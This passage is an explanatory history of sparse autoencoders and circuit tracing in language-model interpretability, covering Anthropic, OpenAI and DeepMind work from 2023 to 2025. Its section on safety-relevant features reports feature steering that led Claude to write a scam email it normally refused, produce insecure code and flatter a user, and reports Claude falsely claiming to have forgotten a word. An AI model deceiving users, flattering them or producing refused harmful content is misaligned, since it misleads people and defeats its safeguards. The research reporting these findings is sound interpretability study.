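Cunningham and colleagues had mixed success on the MLP layers. When a dictionary had twice as many features as neurons, sometimes fewer than half of the features were active enough to study. Anthropic's team avoided much of this problem by resampling. At four points in training, it found the features that had stopped firing and reset them to point toward the activations that the autoencoder was reconstructing worst.

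The two teams also disagreed on whether the encoder and decoder should share weights. Cunningham and colleagues shared them because they thought the direction that detects a feature should be the same as the one that defines it. Bricken and colleagues kept them separate and found that this helped the encoder distinguish similar features. Their three base64 features have similar decoder directions, but their encoder directions are further apart. Separate weights became the usual choice, but they may have a drawback. In small artificial models, *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* found that when features occur together, one of them can fail to fire where it should, and that sharing the weights solves the problem.

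### Doubts at the time

Conjecture's team could check its dictionaries against the true features of its artificial data, but nobody had a list of true features for a real language model. Low reconstruction error wasn't enough, because an autoencoder with a weak sparsity penalty can rebuild activations well and still find the wrong directions. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of dictionary quality and found none, so they combined reading features by hand, reconstruction loss, and counts of how often each feature fired. Cunningham and colleagues found that reconstruction accuracy fell smoothly as sparsity rose, with no obvious point at which to stop, and took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to divide up the activations.

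The features also left out information that the model uses. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the residual stream in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. This is a serious loss, because perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between.

Part of the loss comes from the L1 penalty, which makes every feature weaker than it should be. In the two-dimensional example, the best strength for $c$ isn't 2. At 1.95, the reconstruction loss is 0.0025 and the penalty is 0.195, which gives a total of 0.1975 instead of 0.2. In general, for a single feature of true strength $g$, training minimises

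$$(g - f)^2 + \lambda f,$$

and the minimum is at $f = g - \lambda/2$. Every strength falls short by the same amount, and a feature weaker than $\lambda/2$ disappears altogether. Researchers call this shrinkage, or feature suppression. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, measured it in Pythia-70M. In every layer but the last, the copies were on average less than 90 per cent as long as the original activations. Readjusting the decoder without the penalty, while leaving the encoder alone, undid about 24 per cent of the rise in perplexity, so shrinkage is only part of the explanation. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, later dealt with it by separating the decision about which features are active from the estimate of their strength.

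Rare features were also a problem. Nanda's *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* reproduced Anthropic's main results on another one-layer model. He found no dead features, but more than half of the features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these rare features had the same encoder direction, which he couldn't interpret, and on one input 95 per cent of them fired at once. The same direction appeared again when he retrained from different starting weights. When he trained an autoencoder to avoid it, a similar group formed around a new direction.

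Compute was another obstacle. Bricken and colleagues estimated that an autoencoder for one MLP layer of 10,000 neurons, with 100 features per neuron, would have about 20 billion parameters. Because many features are rare, it might also need a large share of the model's own training data, and could take more compute to train than the model itself. The Conjecture team had raised the same worry in 2022 and thought it might make models without superposition more attractive. Anthropic's researchers were more optimistic, and their summary for general readers, *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, described the next main obstacle as "engineering rather than science". Within a year, *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* reported that OpenAI had trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4.

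## Sparse autoencoders on production models, 2024

The one-layer results left open whether sparse autoencoders would work on the language models people use, and whether anyone could afford to train them. In May 2024, Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported results for the version of Claude 3 Sonnet that customers were using. The company had released this medium-sized model in March. Anthropic kept its size secret, so nobody outside the company could check the work directly.

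### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

The team trained its autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model, where it expected to find abstract features. The residual stream is smaller than an MLP layer, so training takes less compute. It is also the sum of the earlier layers' outputs, so if several layers each contribute part of a feature, which the team calls cross-layer superposition, the parts add up there.

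The autoencoder was nearly the same as in the one-layer work, with a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty. Instead of holding every feature direction at a fixed length, the new version let the lengths vary and multiplied each strength by the length of its direction $d_i$:

$$\lambda \sum_i f_i \,\lVert d_i \rVert$$

Halving a strength and doubling the length of its direction now leaves the penalty unchanged, so the autoencoder gains nothing from it.

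Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of three sizes and counted a feature as dead if it never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Features in the dictionary | Dead share | Live features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.03 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary is 32 times the size of the smallest but has only about 11 times as many live features. Some of the features counted as dead may be very rare, since a feature that fires once in 100 million tokens would probably not appear in the sample. In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on the average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35 per cent that no feature describes.

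### Scaling laws for dictionaries

The compute needed to train an autoencoder is roughly proportional to the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so with fixed compute, doubling the features means halving the steps. To choose between more features and more steps, Templeton and colleagues compared autoencoders by their training loss, with $\lambda$ fixed at 5. Autoencoders with a low loss tended to have more interpretable features and fewer dead ones, although the team had little confidence that this was the best measure.

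They trained many autoencoders with different numbers of features and steps and looked for the best combination at each budget. The lowest achievable loss fell approximately as a power law in compute. The best number of features $F$ and the best number of steps $T$ also grew as power laws, with the features growing somewhat faster. Because the compute $C$ is proportional to $F \times T$, the two exponents must add up to about 1:

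$$F^* \propto C^{a}, \qquad T^* \propto C^{1-a}, \qquad a \text{ somewhat above } \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The best use of 100 times as much compute should therefore be to train somewhat more than 10 times as many features for somewhat fewer than 10 times as many steps. The team warned that this trend might change at larger compute budgets.

Anthropic used scaling laws to choose the length of its largest training run, but about two thirds of the features in that run were still dead. These laws help lower the loss for a given amount of compute, but they don't show that a lower loss means a more accurate set of features.

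### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

One feature in the largest dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues tested its specificity (whether the bridge is the subject whenever the feature is active) and its influence on the model's behaviour.

Bricken and colleagues had tested their Arabic feature by checking for Arabic characters, but text about a bridge can't be identified so simply. Instead, Claude 3 Opus, a larger Anthropic model, rated about 1,000 pieces of text that activated the feature, on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the feature cleanly identifies the text). It rated the strong activations as highly consistent with the interpretation. Weaker activations included text about other tourist attractions, similar bridges and monuments. The tests did not settle whether these reflected the model's confidence, a weak response to related ideas, or an imperfect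 dictionary.

The feature also responds to pictures of the bridge, although the team trained the autoencoder only on text. When the team gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, this feature had the highest average activation of any feature in each language. This was a basic check of sensitivity, meaning whether the feature fires whenever the bridge comes up. Templeton and colleagues had no rigorous way to measure sensitivity, an important gap because Huang and colleagues had found that explanations of neurons often failed on it.

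To test influence, the team steered the model. The activation $x$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction plus an error. The researchers set one feature to a chosen strength $c$, left the error alone, and passed the result to the next layer:

$$x' = x + (c - f_i)\, d_i$$

The researchers set the bridge feature to ten times its highest observed strength at every token position, and Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This is good evidence that the feature represents the bridge, because the researchers had based that interpretation on text that activated the feature and then tested it on prompts that did not.

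Interesting effects usually required setting a feature to values it never reached in the training data, but values around 100 times its maximum there made the model repeat itself or produce nonsense. The team suspected that such large changes were needed because related features normally activate together, and steering changed only one. Steering therefore shows how a feature's direction can affect the output, but it is weaker evidence about what the feature does at its ordinary strength.

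In the same week, Anthropic put the steered model on its website for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model suggested spending $10 on the toll to drive across the Golden Gate Bridge, and its love story was about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic had neither added instructions to the prompt nor retrained the model. The demonstration made the method easy to understand but did not measure its effects. Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) described the original experiments as qualitative and tested steering on social biases.

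### From words to abstract ideas

Many features in Sonnet were more abstract than those in the one-layer model, which had mostly tracked scripts, formats and likely next words. One feature activated on a misspelled variable name, "rihgt", in Python, C and Scheme code, but not on the same misspelling in ordinary English. It also activated on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions, so the team concluded that it represents a broad range of errors in code.

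Steering supported this reading. When the researchers raised the feature to three times its maximum activation on correct code, Claude made up an error message. When they set it to minus five times its maximum on faulty code, Claude gave the output the code would have produced without the bug. With a slightly different prompt, it rewrote the code correctly, though Templeton and colleagues noted that this result depended on details of the prompt.

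Another feature tracks functions that perform addition. It activated on the name of a function that adds two numbers and on a second function that only calls the first, but not on functions that multiply. When the researchers artificially activated it while Claude worked out the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2, Claude answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum.

Some features also looked like intermediate steps in a computation. To complete "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", a model has to connect Bryant to California and then California to Sacramento. Researchers deleted the active features one at a time and measured how much each deletion lowered the score of "Sacramento" relative to "Albany", the most likely wrong capital. The five features with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and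 the Los Angeles Lakers, his team. When the prompt asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team instead, the California and Los Angeles features had little effect.

Researchers would have struggled to find these features by activation strength, because the Lakers feature ranked 70th and the California feature 97th. A linear estimate of each feature's effect, essentially Nanda's attribution patching, had a correlation of about 0.8 with the measured effects over this prompt and one other, compared with 0.12 for activation strength. Templeton and colleagues called the Bryant example somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, the important features mostly described the input or the output, perhaps because the intermediate steps took place in other layers.

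The team also compared randomly sampled features with neurons. For 82 per cent of the features, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so the autoencoder was not simply rediscovering neurons. In automated tests, 100 random features were easier to explain on average than 100 random neurons, and their activations were more specific.

### Safety-relevant features

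Templeton and colleagues found features for security holes in code, flattery, secrecy, scam emails, biological weapons, and AI systems that improve themselves. Several of these changed the model's behaviour when the researchers raised them:

- With the feature for unsafe code at five times its maximum, Claude wrote a program with a buffer overflow, a common security flaw.
- With the flattery feature at the same level, it praised a user who claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses", and called the user an unmatched genius.
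- With the scam feature at ten times its maximum, it wrote a scam email that it normally refused to write.
- With a feature for hatred and slurs at 20 times its maximum, it alternated between racist abuse and condemnation of itself for producing it, which the researchers found unnerving.

Researchers asked Claude to forget a word. Claude said it had, although a transformer cannot delete text that is still in its input. A feature for inner conflict was active just before the answer. When the researchers raised this feature to twice its maximum activation, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not really forget it. Raising a feature for honesty had the same effect.

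The team repeatedly warned against reading too much into these features. A model trained on large amounts of human writing has seen countless stories about liars and killer robots, so it would be surprising if it had no features for them. The researchers thought it more informative to ask when these features activate. Knowing about lies is different from being able to lie, and both are different from actually lying. When the researchers asked Claude about itself, features for ghosts, robots and AI that threatens humanity activated. They pointed out that such a feature might activate because the model is explaining that it is trained to be harmless. They also said that the work did not show that any of the features were useful for safety, only that many might be.

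The researchers compared feature steering with a simpler method on seven concepts. For each concept, they took the model's average activation on one or two examples, subtracted its average activation on examples without the concept, and added the difference to the model's activations. This worked as well as feature steering for two concepts and failed for the other five. The comparison favoured feature steering because they had chosen seven cases in which it already worked. They acknowledged that the simpler method might do as well or better with more examples.

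### What the dictionaries missed

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs. The missing ones may have been too rare in the training text. The team checked 100 to 200 names in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and found that a concept's chance of having its own feature depended mainly on how often it appeared in that text. A dictionary with $N$ live features had an even chance of having a feature for a concept that appeared slightly less than once in $N$ tokens. With 12 million live features, that was slightly less than once in 12 million tokens. If the pattern continues, a dictionary would need about a billion live features to have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

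A dictionary without a feature for a concept can still describe it by combining other features. For example, it can describe New York City with one feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for New York State. So a researcher who finds no feature for a rare concept can't conclude that the model doesn't represent it. This matters for safety because the most dangerous knowledge may be rare.

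Larger dictionaries added new concepts and split existing ones. One San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest.

Templeton and colleagues thought they had probably found orders of magnitude fewer features than existed, even in the one layer they studied. They estimated that finding every feature in every layer with existing methods would take much more compute than training the model itself. The shrinkage that Wright and Sharkey had measured remained a problem, as did the lack of a reliable measure of a dictionary's quality.

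### Better ways to switch features on

Shrinkage and dead features at least had engineering solutions, and researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI worked on both during 2024. The ReLU and the L1 penalty cause trouble by tying together the decisions about which features are active and how strong they are. Suppose a feature's encoder score is 2 when the feature is present and 0.4 when it is absent. A plain ReLU lets the 0.4 through as a false alarm. Subtracting 0.4 from every score removes the false alarm but also reduces the correct strength from 2 to 1.6.

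Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, separated the decisions. Their encoder computes two scores per feature. A gate decides whether the feature is on, and a second score sets its strength:

$$f = \mathbb{1}[\,\text{gate score} > 0\,] \times \text{ReLU}(\text{strength score})$$

The L1 penalty applies only to the gate, so it no longer pushes the strengths down. The gate and strength scores share most of their weights, which keeps the number of extra parameters small. Because an on-or-off gate provides no gradient, the loss includes an extra term that trains the gate scores to rebuild the activation by themselves. This term adds about 50 per cent to the compute for each training step.

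On models with up to 7 billion parameters, gated autoencoders typically needed about half as many active features as ordinary ones for the same accuracy. Correcting an ordinary autoencoder's feature strengths without changing its directions closed only a small part of the gap, so the gated version was evidently learning better directions as well. Human raters who did not know which autoencoder a feature came from found the two kinds about equally readable.

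OpenAI's TopK rule is simpler. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Leo Gao and colleagues computed a score for every feature, kept the $k$ highest and set the rest to zero:

$$f = \text{TopK}\big(W_e(x - b_d)\big)$$

The loss is then just the reconstruction error, with no penalty. In the earlier example, where the activation is (1.2, 1.6) and each encoder row equals the matching direction, the four scores are 1.2, 1.6, 2.0 and 0. With $k = 1$, only $c$ stays active. Its strength is the full 2, compared with 1.95 under the L1 penalty, and the decoder returns the activation exactly. The drawback of TopK is that every token gets the same number of features, whether it is a comma or the end of a difficult argument.

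In July, DeepMind's researchers applied JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold $\theta$. Scores above the threshold pass through unchanged, and scores below it become zero. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 2 and 0.4 become 2 and 0. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) combined JumpReLU with a penalty on the number of active features, the quantity researchers had wanted to minimise.

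The difficulty is training the threshold. On a single activation, moving a threshold slightly almost never changes anything, so there is no gradient. Averaged over many activations, however, the loss changes smoothly, because a higher threshold switches off a feature on the few inputs where its score was only just high enough. For feature $i$, the rate of change is

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) \;\big|\; \text{score} = \theta_i\big] - \lambda\Big)\; p_i(\theta_i)$$

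where $p_i(\theta_i)$ measures how often scores fall near the threshold. The first term is the damage to the reconstruction from switching the feature off, and $\lambda$ is the penalty saved. If the damage is greater than the saving, training lowers the threshold. The team estimated this quantity from scores that fell within a narrow window around the threshold.

| Rule | A feature is active if | What keeps the number of active features low | Main drawback |
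|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | its score is above zero | L1 penalty on strengths | makes strengths too low |
| Gated | its gate score is above zero | L1 penalty on gate scores | more compute for each training step |
| TopK | its score is among the $k$ highest | the fixed value of $k$ | same number of features on every token |
| JumpReLU | its score is above its own threshold | penalty on the number of active features | needs an estimated gradient |

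On Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters, JumpReLU reconstructed activations more accurately than gated autoencoders at the same sparsity, and as accurately as TopK or slightly better. JumpReLU and TopK both produced more features than gated autoencoders that fire on over 10 per cent of tokens. Such features tend to be harder to interpret, but they never made up more than 0.06 per cent of a dictionary. Five human raters found the features of all three types about equally easy to interpret. The improvements were therefore in accuracy for a given number of active features, and nobody had shown that they brought a dictionary closer to the model's real features.

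### Sixteen million features for GPT-4

Gao and colleagues trained a TopK autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens, taken from a layer five sixths of the way through the model. In their tests, up to 90 per cent of features died without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7 per cent in the largest autoencoder by initialising each encoder row to the matching decoder direction and adding a loss term that trained dead features to reconstruct what the live ones missed. By the same definition of a dead feature, OpenAI's autoencoder had about 15 million live features, compared with about 12 million in Anthropic's dictionary, which was twice the size.

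They also fitted a scaling law for the reconstruction error that depends on both the number of features $n$ and the number of active ones $k$:

$$L(n,k) = e^{\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \ln n} + e^{\zeta + \eta \ln k}$$

An autoencoder that always predicted the average activation would have an error of 1. The error has two parts, and only the first shrinks as the dictionary grows. With the fitted constants and $k = 32$, the predicted error is about 0.42 for an autoencoder with 131,072 features and about 0.30 for one with 16.8 million. Each doubling of the dictionary cuts the first part by about 11 per cent, while the second stays at about 0.20. The team suggested that this remaining error might come from unstructured noise in the activations, or from structure that a sparse list of directions can't capture. Larger language models also needed larger autoencoders to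 reach the same error.

Low reconstruction error was not the goal, so Gao and colleagues proposed four other measures of quality and tested most of them on GPT-2 small:

- Downstream loss: how much worse does the language model predict text when the reconstruction replaces the real activations?
- Probe loss: for 61 properties that a good dictionary ought to contain, such as sentiment or the language of a text, how well does the best single feature predict each one?
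- Explainability: does a simple explanation cover the text that activates a feature and exclude the text that doesn't? OpenAI's earlier scores for neurons had let through explanations that were too broad. The new measure used simple patterns of tokens that a computer can check cheaply.
- Ablation sparsity: does removing one feature affect the scores of only a few output tokens? In GPT-2 small, the effects were spread over the equivalent of 10 to 14 per cent of the possible output tokens, compared with 60 per cent for a single dimension of the residual stream.

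Larger dictionaries generally did better on these measures. Increasing the number of active features improved the probe and ablation results but made the features harder to explain. The probe and ablation results began to worsen when the number of active features came close to the number of dimensions.

Downstream loss gave the clearest measure of what the 16-million-feature GPT-4 autoencoder left out. The autoencoder scored 98.2 per cent on the scale that Bricken and colleagues had used. Gao and colleagues considered this figure misleading, because deleting the residual stream, the scale's baseline, does so much damage that even a poor copy scores well. They instead compared the loss with those of models trained on less compute, and found that GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of its compute. They also reported that many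 of the texts that activated their features, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single meaning.

### Gemma Scope

Neither Sonnet nor GPT-4 was open to outside researchers, and each project had covered a single layer. Most university groups could not afford to train dictionaries like these. In August 2024 Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a large set of JumpReLU autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models. It covered the attention output, MLP output and residual stream in every layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter models, as well as three layers of the 27-billion-parameter model.

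The main Gemma Scope release has more than 400 autoencoders and over 30 million features, many of which probably overlap. Counting versions with different levels of sparsity, there are more than 2,000 autoencoders. Dictionary sizes range from about 16,000 to about 1 million features, and each autoencoder was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. The project used over a fifth of GPT-3's training compute and stored about 20 pebibytes (roughly 20 million gigabytes) of activations. Anyone can use the weights, including commercially, if they credit the source.

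Reconstructions of the residual stream raised the language model's loss more than reconstructions of MLP or attention outputs did, even though the share of unexplained variance was similar. Lieberum and colleagues suggested that this is because the residual stream carries everything the later layers read, while a single MLP or attention layer adds only a small part. The autoencoders did best on mathematics problems and worst on a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings, probably because their training text was mostly English. Measured by their effect on the loss, autoencoders trained on the base model worked nearly as well on the chat-tuned version.

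The release included a series of dictionaries of increasing size for the same layer, so that others could study feature splitting, and a set of transcoders, which imitate an MLP layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations. Lieberum and colleagues also listed open problems, including whether the autoencoders find a model's "true" concepts and whether they beat simpler methods on practical tasks. In 2025 Google released Gemma Scope 2. According to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), it provides autoencoders and transcoders for the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

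## How circuit tracing works, 2024 to March 2025

A dictionary lists the features active on a prompt, but it does not show how one feature leads to another. When Templeton and colleagues deleted the California feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model's score for "Sacramento" fell, so the feature mattered. But their dictionary covered a single layer and could not show what had activated the feature or what it did between that layer and the output. To draw a circuit, researchers needed features at many layers and a way to measure the connection between any two of them.

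### Circuits built from autoencoder features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built such circuits for Pythia-70M, one of the small models that Cunningham and colleagues had studied. They trained sparse autoencoders on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of every layer. Each autoencoder splits an activation into features and an error:

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

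Here $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, $v_i$ is its direction, $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. The errors made up 1 to 15 per cent of the variance. Marks and colleagues kept them as nodes in the circuit alongside the features, so the right-hand side equals the activation exactly. Rewriting the model in these terms therefore does not change its behaviour, and the errors show how much of a circuit remains unexplained.

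They used attribution patching, the gradient shortcut Nanda had proposed, to find the nodes that matter. The plain estimate was too low in the earliest layers, so they averaged the gradient over ten steps between the two activations. Their main test was subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", the next verb must agree with "athlete", not the nearer word "managers".

Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. The comparison overstates the advantage, because some of those nodes were errors, each of which is a whole vector rather than a single number like a neuron. The model also did much worse without the errors in the residual stream. Still, the team could interpret the circuits. In the one for the athlete sentence, some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and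 make the matching verb forms more likely. Others detect where the relative clause begins or ends and help carry the subject's singular or plural status past the clause.

They also used a circuit to repair a classifier. They trained it to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by detecting gender. On a balanced set of biographies, its answers matched the person's profession 61.9 per cent of the time and their gender 87.4 per cent of the time. The researchers read the 67 features in its circuit and deleted the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. Agreement with profession rose to 88.5 per cent, and agreement with gender fell to 54.0 per cent, close to chance. They could not do the same with neurons, because almost none were interpretable. The model was small and the researchers had built in the bias themselves, but the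 repair depended on reading individual features correctly, and most earlier circuit studies had not put such readings to practical use.

### Transcoders

The links between features in these circuits hold only for the inputs on which the researchers measured them. This is because of the MLP layers, where an autoencoder feature is usually a combination of many neurons, and each neuron switches on or off depending on everything else in the input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature on one input. Patching can establish that link, but it cannot show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish feature sometimes fires without any effect.

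Dunefsky and colleagues got round the problem by imitating the MLP layer. A transcoder has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it takes the MLP layer's input $x$ and learns to predict the layer's output:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_d z + b_d$$

$$\text{loss} = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

Other researchers had suggested the idea without exploring it. With a transcoder in place of each MLP layer, the contribution of feature $i$ to a later feature $j$ at the same token is a product of two numbers:

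$$z_i \times (d_i \cdot e_j)$$

The vector $d_i$ is the direction that feature $i$ writes, and $e_j$ is the direction that feature $j$ reads. If $d_i \cdot e_j$ is 0.5, feature $i$ adds 2 to the score of feature $j$ on an input where feature $i$ has a strength of 4, and nothing where it is off. The 0.5 is the same on every input, so it describes the transcoders in general. For features at different tokens, the contribution also passes through an attention head, and Dunefsky and colleagues treated the head's attention weights on the prompt as fixed.

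Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda trained transcoders on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. The transcoders matched or beat autoencoders trained on the MLP outputs at every level of sparsity, although the researchers had tuned the learning rate only for the transcoders. In a blind comparison of 50 features from each, they could interpret 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features.

In a harder test, the team tried to work out what a feature does without seeing any text that activates it. For feature 355 in layer 8 of GPT-2 small, they traced the connections backwards and checked which tokens directly drive the features they reached. These were a semicolon at the current position and, before it, years, surnames and an opening bracket. They guessed that the feature fires on semicolons in citations such as "(Vaswani et al. 2017; Elhage et al. 2021)", and the examples that activated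 it most confirmed the guess.

They also returned to the task in which GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. Keeping a handful of transcoder features in the most important MLP layer recovered most of the model's performance, and matching that took many more neurons. Performance dropped sharply when they added the 24th feature, which raised all years about equally. Even the full transcoder did not quite match the original layer.

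### Features that last for many layers

With one transcoder per layer, a circuit can still be needlessly long, because the residual stream carries a feature forward until something changes it, and separate dictionaries find that feature again in every layer. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) give the example of two features that are present from layer $L$ to layer $L+4$. The MLP layers at $L+2$ and $L+3$ combine them into a third feature, which also lasts until $L+4$. Separate dictionaries would list 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features, with arrows between the copies, although three features and two arrows would describe the same computation.

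A crosscoder is a single dictionary that reads from several layers and rebuilds several layers:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{l} W_e^{\,l}\, a^l + b_e\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^{\,l} = W_d^{\,l} f + b_d^{\,l}$$

where $a^l$ is the activation at layer $l$. Each feature has one strength but its own direction in every layer, which turned out to matter. In an 18-layer model at Anthropic, most features lasted for many layers while their directions drifted substantially. The crosscoder described the whole model with far fewer active features than 18 separate autoencoders did. At large budgets, it needed about twice as much compute to reach the same training loss. The team also trained crosscoders on two models at once to compare them.

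For circuits, Lindsey and colleagues preferred features that each read from one layer and write only to that layer and later ones, since a cause has to come before its effect. They called one variant, which predicts the outputs of the MLP layers, a cross-layer transcoder. It lets a researcher trace an effect in layer 10 straight back to a feature in layer 1, without passing through eight copies of that feature in the layers between. Lindsey and colleagues warned that such a description probably differs from the causal steps in the model itself.

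### The cross-layer transcoder

In March 2025, Anthropic's team turned these ideas into a complete method. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) presents the method, which the team developed on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports most of the findings about Haiku.

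The method starts by training a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). At layer $\ell$, its features read the residual stream $x^\ell$:

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_e^{\,\ell}\, x^\ell)$$

As in Gemma Scope, JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold. The CLT then predicts the output $y^\ell$ of the MLP layer from the features at that layer and all earlier ones:

$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_d^{\,\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

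A feature in layer 3 therefore has one direction for the output of layer 3, another for layer 4, and so on to the end of the model. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_\ell \lVert \hat{y}^{\,\ell} - y^\ell \rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\, \lVert W_{d,i}^{\,\ell} \rVert\, a_i^\ell\big)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error in every layer. The second is a penalty on active features, in which $\lVert W_{d,i}^{\,\ell} \rVert$ is the length of all of a feature's output directions joined into one long vector, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants that the researchers choose. Tanh is almost linear near zero and levels off at 1. If $c\,\lVert W_{d,i}^{\,\ell} \rVert$ is 1, feature strengths of 0.1, 1, 3 and 10 give tanh values of about 0.10, 0.76, 0.995 and 1. The penalty is therefore close to a count of the active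 features. Unlike the L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to a feature's strength, it does little to shrink strong features.

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with 300,000 to 10 million features on the 18-layer model and with 300,000 to 30 million on Haiku. The largest had the following properties:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features across all layers | 10 million | 30 million |
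| Active features per token, on average | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |

A CLT takes a lot of compute to train because its features have so many output directions. It has roughly L/2 times as many decoder weights as a set of per-layer transcoders with the same number of features, where L is the number of layers in the model. The team estimated that training a CLT with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on a single Nvidia H100 processor, and that training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,800 hours.

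### Two replacement models

Ameisen and colleagues build what they call a replacement model by swapping the outputs of all the MLP layers for the CLT's predictions, while the attention heads run as usual. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in about 50 per cent of cases on test prompts. The test excluded easy tokens by using only those that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence.

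Small errors in one layer change the input to the next, and the CLT never saw such altered inputs during training. A model that differs from the original half of the time is a poor basis for explaining what the original did. For each prompt, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, the denominators in its layer normalisation and the outputs of its MLP layers.
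2. They replace the MLP layers with CLT features and add an error term at each layer and token, equal to the true output minus the CLT's prediction.
3. They hold the attention patterns and the denominators at their recorded values.

The local replacement model gives exactly the same activations and logits as the original model on the prompt it was built for. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which applies the method to open models, notes that this holds only for that prompt, because the error terms are specific to it.

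Freezing the attention patterns and the denominators also makes the interactions between features linear. An ordinary transformer has three kinds of non-linear step: the function inside the MLP layers, the softmax that sets the attention weights, and layer normalisation. CLT features replace the MLP function, and freezing makes the attention weights and the normalisation denominators constant. One feature's output therefore reaches another's input only through addition and multiplication by fixed numbers. The only non-linear step left is each feature's threshold, which applies after the feature has added up its inputs. Elhage and colleagues had used this freezing method on attention-only models in 2021.

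### From features to an attribution graph

An attribution graph for a prompt has a node for each token of the input, each active feature at each token position, each error term, and each of the likely next tokens. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the virtual weight between them. It is called virtual because no such weight exists in the original model. For two features it is

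$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(d_s^{\,\ell}\big)^{\!\top} J_{\ell}\; e_t$$

Here $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the direction the source writes into layer $\ell$, $e_t$ is the direction the target reads, and $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the layers of the source and target. The matrix $J_\ell$ adds up every route between the two positions through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads.

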